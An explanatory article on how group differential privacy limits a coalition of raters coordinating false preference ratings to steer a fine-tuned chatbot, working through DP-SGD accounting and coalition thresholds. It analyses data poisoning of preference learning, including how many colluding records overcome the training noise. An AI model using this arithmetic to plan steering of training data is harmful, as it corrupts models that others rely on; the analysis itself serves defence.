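# Group differential privacy bounds as limits on coalition steering of trained models

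## What is differential privacy, and why might it limit a group's power over a model?

A randomised procedure for handling data is differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any outcome only by a bounded amount. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2006) set out this definition as a way to publish statistics without exposing the people behind them. Engineers have since applied it to training machine-learning models, where it also limits how much power one person has over the model by limiting how much their record can affect it. The limit is weaker for groups, because many small effects can add up to a large one.

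Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on ratings from 10,000 people. Fine-tuning is further training, on a fairly small and specialised dataset, of a model that has already learned from a lot of general text. Each person reads two answers to a question about personal finance and marks the better one. Several hundred of them have agreed in advance to mark whichever answer is favourable to a particular investment fund, even if they think the other answer is better. They form a coalition, which is a group of people who coordinate what they submit as training data. They want to steer the model, which means raising the probability that training produces a model with a behaviour they want, in this case recommending the fund.

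Some coalitions aren't trying to cheat the public. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) describes job applicants who all put the same formatting tag into their résumés so that a skill-profiling algorithm learns to associate the tag with a sought-after skill. A mathematical limit on steering applies equally to these applicants and to the fund's friends.

The company in the example is doing preference learning, which means training a model on people's judgements of which of several answers is best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Some comparisons come from the open internet. *compar:IA* (2026) describes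 a French government platform where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one. Feedback from ordinary users lacks quality control, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, and users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently.

Ordinary preference learning sets no fixed limit on what such a voter can do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that under one existing method a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the learned model almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeller disagrees with everyone else and gets its way by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also found that strategyproof methods, under which no labeller ever gains by misreporting, can perform poorly. With ten labellers, any such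 method delivers, in the worst case, at most a tenth of the average benefit of the best model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to exaggeration. When labellers can misstate only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule.

However, strategyproofness only covers one person lying at a time. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee that extends to groups. People may still gain by lying, but each record can change the odds of any outcome by at most a known factor.

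### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. In the example, D might hold 10,000 honest ratings and D′ the same ratings with one of them falsified. Write M for the training procedure and S for any set of models, such as all the models that recommend the fund. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

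Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D) ∈ S) + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much a probability can fall as well as how much it can rise.

The probabilities here come from the randomness of training, with the data held fixed. If the company trained a thousand models on the same ratings with fresh random numbers each time, and about ten recommended the fund, the probability of that recommendation would be roughly 1%. The coalition may know everything except the random numbers. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume an attacker who knows the full training set, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn in the actual run.

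Differentially private training requires some randomness. A deterministic procedure whose output depends on its data produces different models from at least two datasets. If we convert one of those datasets into the other by changing one record at a time, at some step a single record moves the probability of a particular model from 0 to 1, which differential privacy does not allow.

If an event has a 1% probability before one record changes, and δ is small enough to ignore, three values of ε allow the following:

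| ε | Factor e^ε | Lowest probability afterwards | Highest probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.90% | 1.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37% | 2.72% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.0003% | 99.97% |

The last figure requires a second step because multiplying 1% by 2,981 gives far more than 100%, which places no limit on the probability. The formula also applies to the opposite event, that the model does not recommend the fund. The probability of that event is 99%, and it can shrink by a factor of at most 2,981, to 0.03%.

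An ε of 8 is an ordinary choice, yet it hardly limits the influence of even one rating. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML* that analysts typically keep ε below one for common database queries and relax it to ten or less in deep learning. The formula gives only an upper bound, though, and a real record may have far less influence. When Ma and colleagues attacked privately trained models, they did less damage than their own theorems allowed.

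Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets the additive term δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, such as the release of the entire dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. For 10,000 ratings, that means far below 0.0001. For steering, δ matters most when the coalition wants something that would otherwise never happen. If honest ratings give no chance of a model that recommends the fund, one liar cannot raise that chance at all when δ = 0, and can raise it to at most δ when δ is positive.

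Definitions also differ on what counts as changing a record. Many count adding or removing one record, while others count replacing one record with another. Replacing a true rating with a false one amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a bound on misreporting derived from an add-or-remove budget must use roughly twice the ε.

### Why a privacy guarantee is also a cap on influence

Privacy researchers usually consider a snoop who sees the finished model and wants to know which rating one person submitted. If the model was about as likely under either rating, it is poor evidence of which one the person gave. The same ratio of probabilities limits a person who picks a rating in the hope of getting a certain model, because when that model is about as likely under either rating, the choice barely changes the chance of getting it.

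Soon after differential privacy was defined, McSherry and Talwar concluded in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that participants in a differentially private mechanism have limited effect on the outcome, and therefore limited incentive to lie. Ma and colleagues made the corresponding argument for machine learning by bounding how far an attacker who alters a fixed number of training items can shift the distribution of learned models.

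The cap holds whatever outcome the liar wants, because S can be any set of models. It also holds whatever everyone else submits. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explicitly allows for an adversary who controls some or even all of the other records. The cap is therefore the same for the five-hundredth person to join a coalition as for the first.

Customers will mostly use the model through a product, and the cap still applies there. Suppose the company compresses the trained model, adds a filter and puts the result in an app. Some set T of trained models leads the app to recommend the fund to a given customer, and the guarantee covers T because it covers every set of models. This property is called post-processing. Dwork and Roth prove it with essentially this argument, plus an averaging step for later stages that are random.

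Post-processing preserves the guarantee as long as the later stages don't use the ratings again. If the company uses the same 10,000 ratings to train a second model, both runs draw on the privacy budget, and in the simplest accounting their ε's and δ's add. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that choosing the training settings by trial and error on the ratings also uses some of the budget.

### How private training works

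The standard private training method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, in the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves a model in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one: the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would raise the error on that record fastest. The step then moves the parameters the opposite way, along the average. A record with a longer gradient pulls harder on the average, and nothing bounds that length in advance. A step of DP-SGD supplies the bound, then covers what is left with noise:

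1. Sample. Each of the N records enters the batch independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size. With 10,000 ratings and L = 100, q is 1%.
2. Clip. Training computes the gradient g of each sampled record and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than the threshold C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Sum. Training adds the clipped gradients together. No record can now contribute a vector longer than C.
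4. Add noise. Every coordinate of the sum receives random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where the multiplier σ sets the strength of the protection.
5. Update. Training divides the noisy sum by L, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters.

If C = 1 and σ = 4, a false rating whose gradient had length 50 before clipping pushes the sum by 1, while the noise typically moves it by about 4 along the same line, in either direction. Each gradient has to be clipped before the sum. Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging usually suffices for those purposes. Here, that would shorten the whole step, but one enormous gradient could still determine its direction.

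Each noisy sum is a differentially private release, and the update that follows is post-processing. The finished model's privacy guarantee therefore depends on all the steps. Adding the ε of every step gives a valid total, but a needlessly large one. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. They bounded its moments, which add up from step to step, and converted the result back into ε and δ only at the end. Under their analysis, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps give about twice the ε.

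For q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the paper's accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem available at the time gave 9.34. Both calculations apply to the same model, trained with the same noise. The privacy budget ε is a proven upper limit, so a better proof can lower it without retraining the model.

### What counts as one record

All of these numbers depend on what the company treats as a record. The *unit of privacy* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, equates the unit with the chosen definition of neighbouring datasets. A record may be one sequence of text when a company fine-tunes on documents, or one comparison in preference learning. It may also be everything one person supplied, which makes the guarantee user-level and often requires a modified training method.

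In the opening example each person gave a single rating, so a privacy budget per comparison was the same as a budget per person. The two differ if everyone gives twenty ratings. A budget of ε = 1 per comparison then limits the effect of each comparison separately, so a dishonest rater can combine the effects of twenty, whereas a budget of ε = 1 per person limits their combined effect. Dwork and Roth illustrate the difference with a film recommender that hides any single rating a viewer gave but not the viewer's enthusiasm for cowboy westerns. Because the system limits a viewer's influence only to the extent that it hides their data, the viewer's whole history may affect the recommendations far more than one rating could.

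The limit on a coalition depends on its size k, counted in the unit the guarantee protects. Three hundred people who each contribute twenty comparisons form a coalition of size k = 6,000 under a per-comparison guarantee, and of size k = 300 under a per-person one.

A large enough group can outweigh the noise even if each member submits only one rating. If 500 of the 10,000 raters push the same way, about five of them land in an average batch of 100. Their clipped gradients can add up to a length of 5C, which is more than the typical noise of 4C in that direction. The definition of differential privacy compares only datasets that differ in one record, so we still need to work out what it guarantees when k records change together.

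## How does a guarantee for one record weaken for a group of k?

The one-record guarantee implies a guarantee for groups, because any dataset can be turned into any other of the same size by changing one record at a time. Let D₀ be the 10,000 honest ratings. Falsifying one coalition member's rating gives D₁, falsifying a second member's gives D₂, and so on up to D_k, the dataset the company receives. Each dataset differs from the previous one in a single record, so the guarantee holds at every step. Nobody trains on the intermediate datasets, which exist only for the proof.

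### The factor e^(kε)

When δ = 0, a case known as pure differential privacy, the proof takes one line. Let p_i be the probability that training on D_i produces a model in S, the set of models that recommend the fund. Then p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀, p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀, and after k links

p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p₀.

By the group privacy theorem in Dwork and Roth, a mechanism that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for a group of k records. At ε = 0.1, ten coordinated ratings can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.72, the same limit as for a single rating at ε = 1. For a hundred ratings, the limit is about 22,000.

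Dwork and Roth regard this weakening as desirable. They point out that if a survey replaced all its cancer patients with healthy teenagers, the share of respondents who regularly run three miles should change. Likewise, a company that collects 10,000 ratings would want a different chatbot if all 10,000 were different. The bound therefore has to become loose enough to allow such changes somewhere between one record and all of them.

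### How δ grows

With a positive δ, each link multiplies the previous probability by e^ε and then adds δ. Two links give

p₂ ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × p₀ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) × p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε).

The second link has multiplied the δ from the first. After k links the additive part is a geometric series, δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), so

p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ_k, where δ_k = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the additive term in this exact form. Each of the k terms in the series is at most e^((k−1)ε), so δ_k is at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ, which is the bound in Dwork and Roth. Vadhan's textbook gives a looser bound, k × e^(kε) × δ.

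For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, δ_k is 0.0003 at k = 4, 0.017 at k = 8, 0.95 at k = 12 and 2.57 at k = 13. No probability exceeds 1, so from k = 13 the bound no longer limits the probability of any event, even one that honest data would never produce. The rounded versions reach this point sooner, at k = 11 for Dwork and Roth's and k = 10 for Vadhan's, so the choice of formula alone can lower the threshold by two or three records.

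For ε = 8 and the same δ, the additive term is 0.03 at k = 2 and 89 at k = 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound places no limit on the influence of a group of three people.

In general, the bound becomes vacuous once e^(kε) exceeds 1 + (e^ε − 1)/δ. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, summarise this as a group size of the order of log(1/δ)/ε. Because δ enters only through its logarithm, reducing it does little for groups. At ε = 1, cutting δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises this group size only from 13 records to 24, while cutting ε to 0.1 and keeping δ at 10⁻⁵ raises it to 93.

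Some procedures do lose their protection at about this group size. Suppose the company also asks each person to name one product that the chatbot should know about. It counts the mentions of each named product, adds random noise to each count, and lists the products whose noisy count exceeds 11.82. The noise follows a Laplace distribution and exceeds any positive number t with probability e^(−t)/2. This procedure has a budget of (1, 10⁻⁵) for adding or removing one answer. A product that nobody names is never listed. A single false mention would get it listed with probability 0.00001, and twelve would do so with probability 0.58.

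Bun and Steinke observe that "stability-based" techniques, including this list, exploit the breakdown in group privacy. No theorem about all (1, 10⁻⁵) procedures can guarantee protection against a dozen liars, because it would also have to hold for the list. A better bound requires knowing more about the procedure than one (ε, δ) pair.

### Keeping the whole curve

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaced the pair (ε, δ) with a curve called the trade-off function, f. A judge sees the finished model and must decide whether the company trained it on D or on a neighbour D′. The judge picks a set S of possible models and chooses D′ if the finished model is in S. The first error rate, α, is the probability that training on D produces a model in S. The second is the probability that training on D′ produces a model outside S. For every judge whose first error rate is α,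 the second is at least f(α).

For a coalition, S is the behaviour it wants. If honest ratings produce that behaviour with probability α, one false rating can raise the probability to at most F(α) = 1 − f(α), and a second can raise it to at most F(F(α)). Dong and colleagues proved that the bound for k changes is F applied k times to α, and that no smaller bound holds for every procedure with the same curve f.

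An ordinary (ε, δ) budget also has a curve, where F(x) is the smallest of 1, e^ε × x + δ, and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − x). The derivation of δ_k above used only the middle expression. The last one comes from applying the guarantee to the opposite event, and it becomes smaller than the middle one once the probability x is fairly high, above about 27% for ε = 1.

Using the tighter of the bounds on an event and its opposite at every link gives a stronger limit even in the pure case. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and ten false ratings, a behaviour that starts at 30% can reach 69%, whereas applying the ten-record guarantee once to the opposite event allows 74%. With the (1, 10⁻⁵) budget, a behaviour that starts at zero can reach certainty only at k = 23 instead of 13, but this adds little protection because the bound already allows 97% at k = 14.

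### Gaussian noise gives a better curve

The gain is much larger when the procedure adds Gaussian noise. A procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling two normal distributions apart from one draw, when both have variance 1 and their means differ by μ. If one record can shift a published sum by at most some distance, and the noise has a standard deviation σ times that distance, then μ = 1/σ. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

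F(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(x) + μ).

If we apply this twice, the inner Φ cancels against the outer Φ⁻¹ and leaves Φ(Φ⁻¹(x) + 2μ). After k applications the shift is kμ, so a coalition of k multiplies μ by k.

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private. A Gaussian mechanism with a budget of (1, 10⁻⁵) has μ ≈ 0.268 for one record. For a group of four coordinated records, μ is about 1, and for a group of eleven it is almost 3.

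Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Bun and Steinke introduced, gives the same result in different units. It limits the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and gives more weight to extreme probability ratios as its order α rises. A procedure satisfies the definition with parameter ρ if the divergence between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most ρα for every α above 1. For a group of k records, the parameter becomes k²ρ.

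Their proof also adds one record at a time. Let P, R and Q be the distributions of trained models on D₀, D_(k−1) and D_k. Rényi divergence does not obey the ordinary triangle inequality, but Bun and Steinke proved a substitute:

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ (kα/(kα − 1)) × D_β(P‖R) + D_(kα)(R‖Q), with β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

Suppose the result holds for k − 1 records, so that the first divergence is at most (k − 1)²ρβ. The first term is then at most k(k − 1)ρα. The second term is a divergence between neighbours, so it is at most kρα. Their sum is therefore at most k²ρα.

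A Gaussian mechanism has ρ = μ²/2, so multiplying μ by k multiplies ρ by k², and k²ρ is exact for this mechanism. The square therefore doesn't mean that the ρ guarantee weakens faster than the μ guarantee.

The table applies each form of the group privacy bound to the same Gaussian mechanism, with a budget of (1, 10⁻⁵). It gives the highest probability that k changes could produce for a behaviour that starts at 1%. The first column of results uses kε and δ_k, applied to both the behaviour and its absence.

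| k | From kε and δ_k | From the (1, 10⁻⁵) curve | From μ = 0.268 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 54.6% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.2% | 42.8% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 53.4% |
| 13 | 100% | 99.995% | 87.7% |

A bound's threshold size is the smallest k at which the bound no longer rules out a stated change. For a rise from 1% to 50%, the threshold size is 4 if an analyst knows only ε and δ, and 9 if the analyst also knows that the noise is Gaussian. The mechanism and the coalition are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the analyst knows. A developer who publishes only ε and δ omits the information needed to justify the larger figure.

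Converting the Gaussian guarantee back into an (ε, δ) pair can again hide its advantage. For nine records, the guarantee caps a 1% probability at 53%. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the same guarantee corresponds to ε ≈ 12.6, which permits a factor of about 300,000 and looks worthless. For steering, it is more useful to read the ceiling for a given starting probability directly off the curve.

### Accounting for DP-SGD

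DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise at every step, but each step uses a random batch, so the curve for the whole run isn't exactly Gaussian. Researchers usually obtained a group guarantee by computing the budget for one record and then applying the group privacy lemma, which converts it to kε and a larger δ. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) identified two weaknesses in this method.

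The lemma is loose because it uses a single (ε, δ) pair and must hold for every procedure with that pair, even unusual ones like the product list. It is also numerically unstable. To guarantee a group δ of 10⁻⁶, the analyst needs a one-record δ smaller by a factor of k × e^(kε). If k = 9 and the one-record ε is 5, the required δ is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Lowering δ also raises ε, which then requires a still smaller δ. For 2,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶, Ganesh found that Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for every group of nine or more.

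Libraries that track privacy loss with Rényi divergences use a different conversion, which is also loose. As Jiang and colleagues explain, each time the group doubles in size, the bound on the divergence triples and the order α halves. Reaching a group of 64 takes six doublings, which multiply the bound by 729. A group of 65 has to be treated as a group of 128. The conversion to 64 also has to start from an order of at least 128, but standard libraries typically search orders from 2 to 100.

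Ganesh analyses the group from the start instead of converting a guarantee for one record. Suppose a coalition adds k records to the data. The number J that land in a given batch follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability q. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, so these J records shift the sum of gradients by at most JC, and by that much only if their gradients all point the same way. In units of C, telling the datasets with and without the coalition's records apart from one step is therefore no easier than telling a Gaussian centred on 0 from a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each possible value of J and weighted by its probability, all with standard deviation σ. A program computes the privacy loss of this pair for one step, combines it over all the steps and calculates δ for any ε.

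No sharper general analysis is possible if an observer can see the model after every step. Ganesh shows this with a one-parameter training problem in which the coalition's gradients all equal −1 and everyone else's equal 0, so the run matches the mixture exactly. Releasing only the final model reveals less, but he conjectures that for general non-convex training, which includes training neural networks, the difference is marginal and may be zero.

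He then compared the two methods on a common benchmark setting, 20 passes over the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. With the direct method, ε grew almost in proportion to k even where it had reached about 50. With the lemma, it grew exponentially over the same range. Jiang and colleagues, who also analyse sampling and groups together, report that their method reaches the same group guarantee with less than a tenth of the noise in several practical settings. A developer who sets out to protect groups can therefore add much less noise. These methods help less if the developer has already trained with an ε meant for one record, because even proportional growth makes a moderate ε too large to give much protection to a group of a few records.

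Sampling helps by spreading the coalition's records across batches. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on the fact that a batch rarely contains a large part of a group. At a sampling rate of 1%, 1.98% of batches contain exactly one of two given records, and only 0.01% contain both.

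But a coalition's records don't need to be in the same batch, because pushes in the same direction from different batches accumulate in the model's parameters. The coalition shifts the average step by kq, in units of C, against noise of σ. Over T steps the total shift grows with T and the total noise with √T, so the group's μ is roughly kq√T/σ. For the run described in the previous section, with q = 1%, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, μ is about 0.25k. Sampling makes one record's contribution small, but ten added records still contribute ten times as much. By this estimate, they could raise a 1% probability to somewhat under 60%.

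### Can the growth be closer to √k?

The ε of DP-SGD grows only with the square root of the number of steps, but this does not imply the same growth with the number of liars. Dwork and Roth warn that the improved bounds for repeated releases cannot yield the same gains for groups, even when δ = 0.

With Gaussian noise, k records that affect one release can shift it k times as far as one record can, but the release still has only one draw of noise, so the privacy parameter rises from μ to kμ. When one record affects k separate releases, the combined parameter is only √k × μ, because each release has fresh noise and the errors partly cancel.

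*Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a group bound that grows with the square root of k. The bound is μ = √(kE)/σ, where E is the number of passes over the data, and it depends on two changes to the training method. First, training shuffles the data before each pass and divides it into batches, so every record appears exactly once per pass and k records can affect at most k batches. Second, training clips the combined gradient of the whole batch to length C, whereas DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately. A batch's clipped gradient can then shift by at most 2C, however many coalition records the batch contains. With noise of standard deviation 2Cσ, each affected batch contributes 1/σ, and the contributions from at most kE batches combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

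The bound grows slowly with k because it is already weak for one record. One enormous gradient can still dominate a batch that is clipped as a whole, so the bound has to allow one malicious record nearly as much influence on a batch as many. The proof also assumes an observer who knows how many coalition records fell into every batch, which loses much of the protection from random sampling.

With batches of 100 from 10,000 ratings, 100 passes and σ = 4, the √k bound gives μ = 2.5√k, while the standard analysis of DP-SGD gives about 0.25k, measuring noise in units of 2C for both methods. For a single record, μ is therefore ten times as large under the √k bound. Both reach 25 at k = 100, where neither offers meaningful protection. Under batch clipping, μ is still at most 25 if someone replaces all 10,000 ratings, because none of the 10,000 steps can shift by more than 2C.

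In a disclaimer under their abstract, van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are significantly weaker than existing ones and that their result does not improve on earlier work. Applied to standard DP-SGD, their analysis beats the linear bound only for groups larger than the whole dataset, and they conclude that the √k dependence does not carry over. For DP-SGD as developers use it, μ should be treated as growing in proportion to k.

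### A false report replaces a true one

The chain at the start of this section had k links because each link replaced one true rating with a false one. That count is right if the guarantee covers replacement, as Dong and colleagues' definition does. Jiang and colleagues call this version "bounded" because the dataset's size stays fixed, and they call the version based on adding or removing records "unbounded".

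Under an add-or-remove guarantee, replacing a true report with a false one counts as a removal plus an addition, so k false reports count as up to 2k changes. If the budget of (1, 10⁻⁵) covers only adding or removing a record, the formula for δ_k stops giving a useful bound at seven false ratings instead of thirteen. The smallest group for which the guarantee permits an outcome's probability to rise from 1% to 50% falls from 4 to 2 when the analyst knows only ε and δ, and from 9 to 5 with the Gaussian curve.

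The theorem in Ganesh covers pairs of datasets in which one is the other plus up to k extra records. Bounding the effect of a coalition that swaps true ratings for false ones therefore requires applying the theorem twice, once for removing the true ratings and once for adding the false ones.

In preference learning, a rater who lies can actually cause the doubling that the proof allows for. Under the usual logistic loss, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison reverses the direction of its gradient. If the true and false gradients are both long enough to be clipped to length C, replacing the true one with the false one moves the sum of the gradients by 2C, twice as far as if the rater had not taken part.

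A coalition can also submit ratings through newly opened accounts. If those accounts would not otherwise exist, the right baseline is the dataset without them, so k false ratings count as k additions.

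## What can a coalition gain under the bound, and at what size does the bound stop mattering?

The group privacy bound limits probabilities, but people join a coalition for what they expect to gain. McSherry and Talwar showed how to get from one to the other. Let g be the value that some person places on each model that training could produce, and suppose that g is never negative. The person's expected gain is the sum, over all possible models, of each model's value times its probability. If k false records can multiply any probability by at most e^(kε), they can multiply each term of that sum by at most e^(kε), and therefore

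E[g(M(D_k))] ≤ e^(kε) × E[g(M(D₀))],

where E is the average over the randomness of training. Suppose that a recommendation would earn the fund's managers £1 million, and that honest ratings produce one with a probability of 1%. The managers can then expect £10,000. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten false ratings can raise that to at most about £27,200.

The converse also holds. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, sets g to 1 for the models in some set S and 0 for all others, which turns the inequality for one record back into the definition of pure differential privacy. Limiting what anyone can gain, for every possible g, is therefore equivalent to pure differential privacy.

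Roth cautions that the inequality fails if g can be negative. Suppose a rater gains £99 if the model recommends the fund and loses £1 if it doesn't. At a probability of 1%, the rater's expected gain is zero, so any increase is infinite as a ratio. The rater's influence is still small, but we need to measure it as a difference. For values between −1 and 1, Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, show that one false record can raise the expectation by at most 2(e^ε − 1). For values between 0 and 1, the limit is e^ε − 1 for one liar and e^(kε) − 1 for k liars.

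### Side payments

Members of a coalition may pay each other. One rater might accept a worse chatbot in return for a share of another's profits, so a limit on each member's own gain from the model would not determine whether the scheme is worth joining. McSherry and Talwar's inequality covers this case because g can be the sum of all the members' utilities, which payments between members don't change. The coalition can therefore multiply its total expected utility by at most e^(kε), however it divides the proceeds.

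The sum can also include people who submit no ratings, such as the fund's managers. In the example, ten false ratings raise the managers' expected payoff by at most about £17,200, so they can't profitably pay ten raters more than about £1,720 each. For twenty ratings the limit is about £63,900, or £3,190 each. The bound allows a higher bribe per rater in the larger coalition because each additional record multiplies the maximum expected payoff.

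Taking part in more rounds of training raises the factor just as recruiting more members does. If the same ten people take part in three rounds, each with ε = 0.1, the budgets add up and the factor grows from about 2.7 to about 20.

### Why not rule out any gain?

A stricter standard would forbid coalitions from gaining anything. Goldberg and Hartline studied this standard for auctions and similar sales in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (2004). They call a mechanism t-truthful if no coalition of up to t bidders can raise its members' combined utility by misstating what the goods are worth to them. An older standard, group strategyproofness, requires only that any lie that benefits one member must hurt another. Goldberg and Hartline reject it as too weak, since the member who gains could compensate the one who loses.

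They proved that for any t of 2 or more, the only t-truthful mechanisms are posted prices, where the seller offers each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. To see why, suppose that Ann's bid affects how well Bob does, and divide a change in her bid into m equal steps. If Ann's true valuation is at the start of a step, Bob's gain from that step can't exceed what Ann loses by misstating her valuation, or the two of them would profit. In a truthful auction, Ann's losses over all m steps total at most 1/m of a fixed amount. Since m can be as large as we like, Bob's gain from the whole change is at most zero. The same argument applies to the reverse change, so Ann's bid can't affect Bob at all.

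This makes t-truthfulness expensive even for a seller with unlimited stock. If valuations lie between £1 and £1,000, Goldberg and Hartline's result implies that a t-truthful seller's expected profit can be as low as about a seventh of what the best single price would have earned. Their theorem doesn't cover preference learning, but the same difficulty arises there. A company collects ratings so that one person's judgement can improve the answers other people receive, and a method that prevented this couldn't learn from the ratings.

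Goldberg and Hartline therefore relaxed the standard, requiring only that coalitions of up to t bidders have no profitable lie in most runs of a randomised auction. Differential privacy instead allows a coalition to always have a profitable lie, but limits the profit.

### Does the limit run out at k = 1/ε?

*Privacy and Mechanism Design*, a survey by Pai and Roth (2013), describes truthful reporting as a 2kε-approximate dominant strategy for a coalition of k. Lying can therefore add at most 2kε to a member's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever everyone else does. Pai and Roth derive this from the approximation e^(kε) ≈ 1 + kε, which they state for k much smaller than 1/ε. This suggests that the bound becomes vacuous as k approaches 1/ε, which is ten records for ε = 0.1.

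The simplest formulas stop being useful at even smaller coalition sizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, nobody can gain more than 1, and 2kε reaches 1 at k = 0.5/ε. The more exact e^(kε) − 1 passes 1 at k = 0.69/ε. Both formulas discard information by replacing the member's expected utility under honest ratings with its highest possible value. For a behaviour that starts at 1%, ten false ratings at ε = 0.1 can add at most 1.7 percentage points, whereas e^(kε) − 1 gives a limit of 172 points, which is more than the whole scale.

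A better formula uses the guarantee twice, once for the behaviour and once for its absence. Let p₀ be the probability of the behaviour under honest ratings and p₁ its probability after k false ones. The guarantee requires both

p₁ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ and 1 − p₀ ≤ e^(kε) × (1 − p₁).

The difference p₁ − p₀ is largest when both hold with equality, which happens at p₀ = 1/(e^(kε) + 1). The largest possible shift is then

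(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1).

At k = 0.69/ε, where the simple formula no longer gives a useful limit, a coalition can raise an outcome's probability by at most 33 percentage points. The maximum increase is 46 points at k = 1/ε, from 27% to 73%, and 91 points at k = 3/ε.

No better formula follows from the kε guarantee alone. However, applying the tighter inequality at each step from D₀ to D_k, as in the previous section, lowers the largest possible shift to 1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k. That is 39 percentage points at k = 1/ε and 78 at k = 3/ε.

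Some procedures allow shifts this large. Suppose the company counts the votes for the fund, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, and recommends the fund if the noisy count exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 5 votes above the honest count and ε = 0.1, the probability of a recommendation is 30%. If ten people switch their votes to the fund, the probability rises to 70%.

So 1/ε is a reasonable guide to the size at which a coalition could have a large effect on an outcome that was already fairly likely, but the bound does not become vacuous at that size.

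### The threshold size depends on the target

To find the threshold size for a particular change, we can solve p₁ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ for k:

k ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/ε.

With ε = 0.1, raising a probability from 30% to 60% takes at least 7 false records, and raising it from one in a million to 50% takes at least 132. Applying the bound to the opposite event gives a second condition, k ≥ ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))/ε, and the coalition has to satisfy both. The table shows each condition for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and the threshold from the link-by-link calculation, which is the strictest of the three.

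| Change in probability | From the behaviour | From its absence | Link by link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 1% to 50% | 40 | 7 | 40 |
| One in a million to 50% | 132 | 7 | 132 |
| 50% to 99% | 7 | 40 | 40 |
| 1% to 99% | 46 | 46 | 79 |

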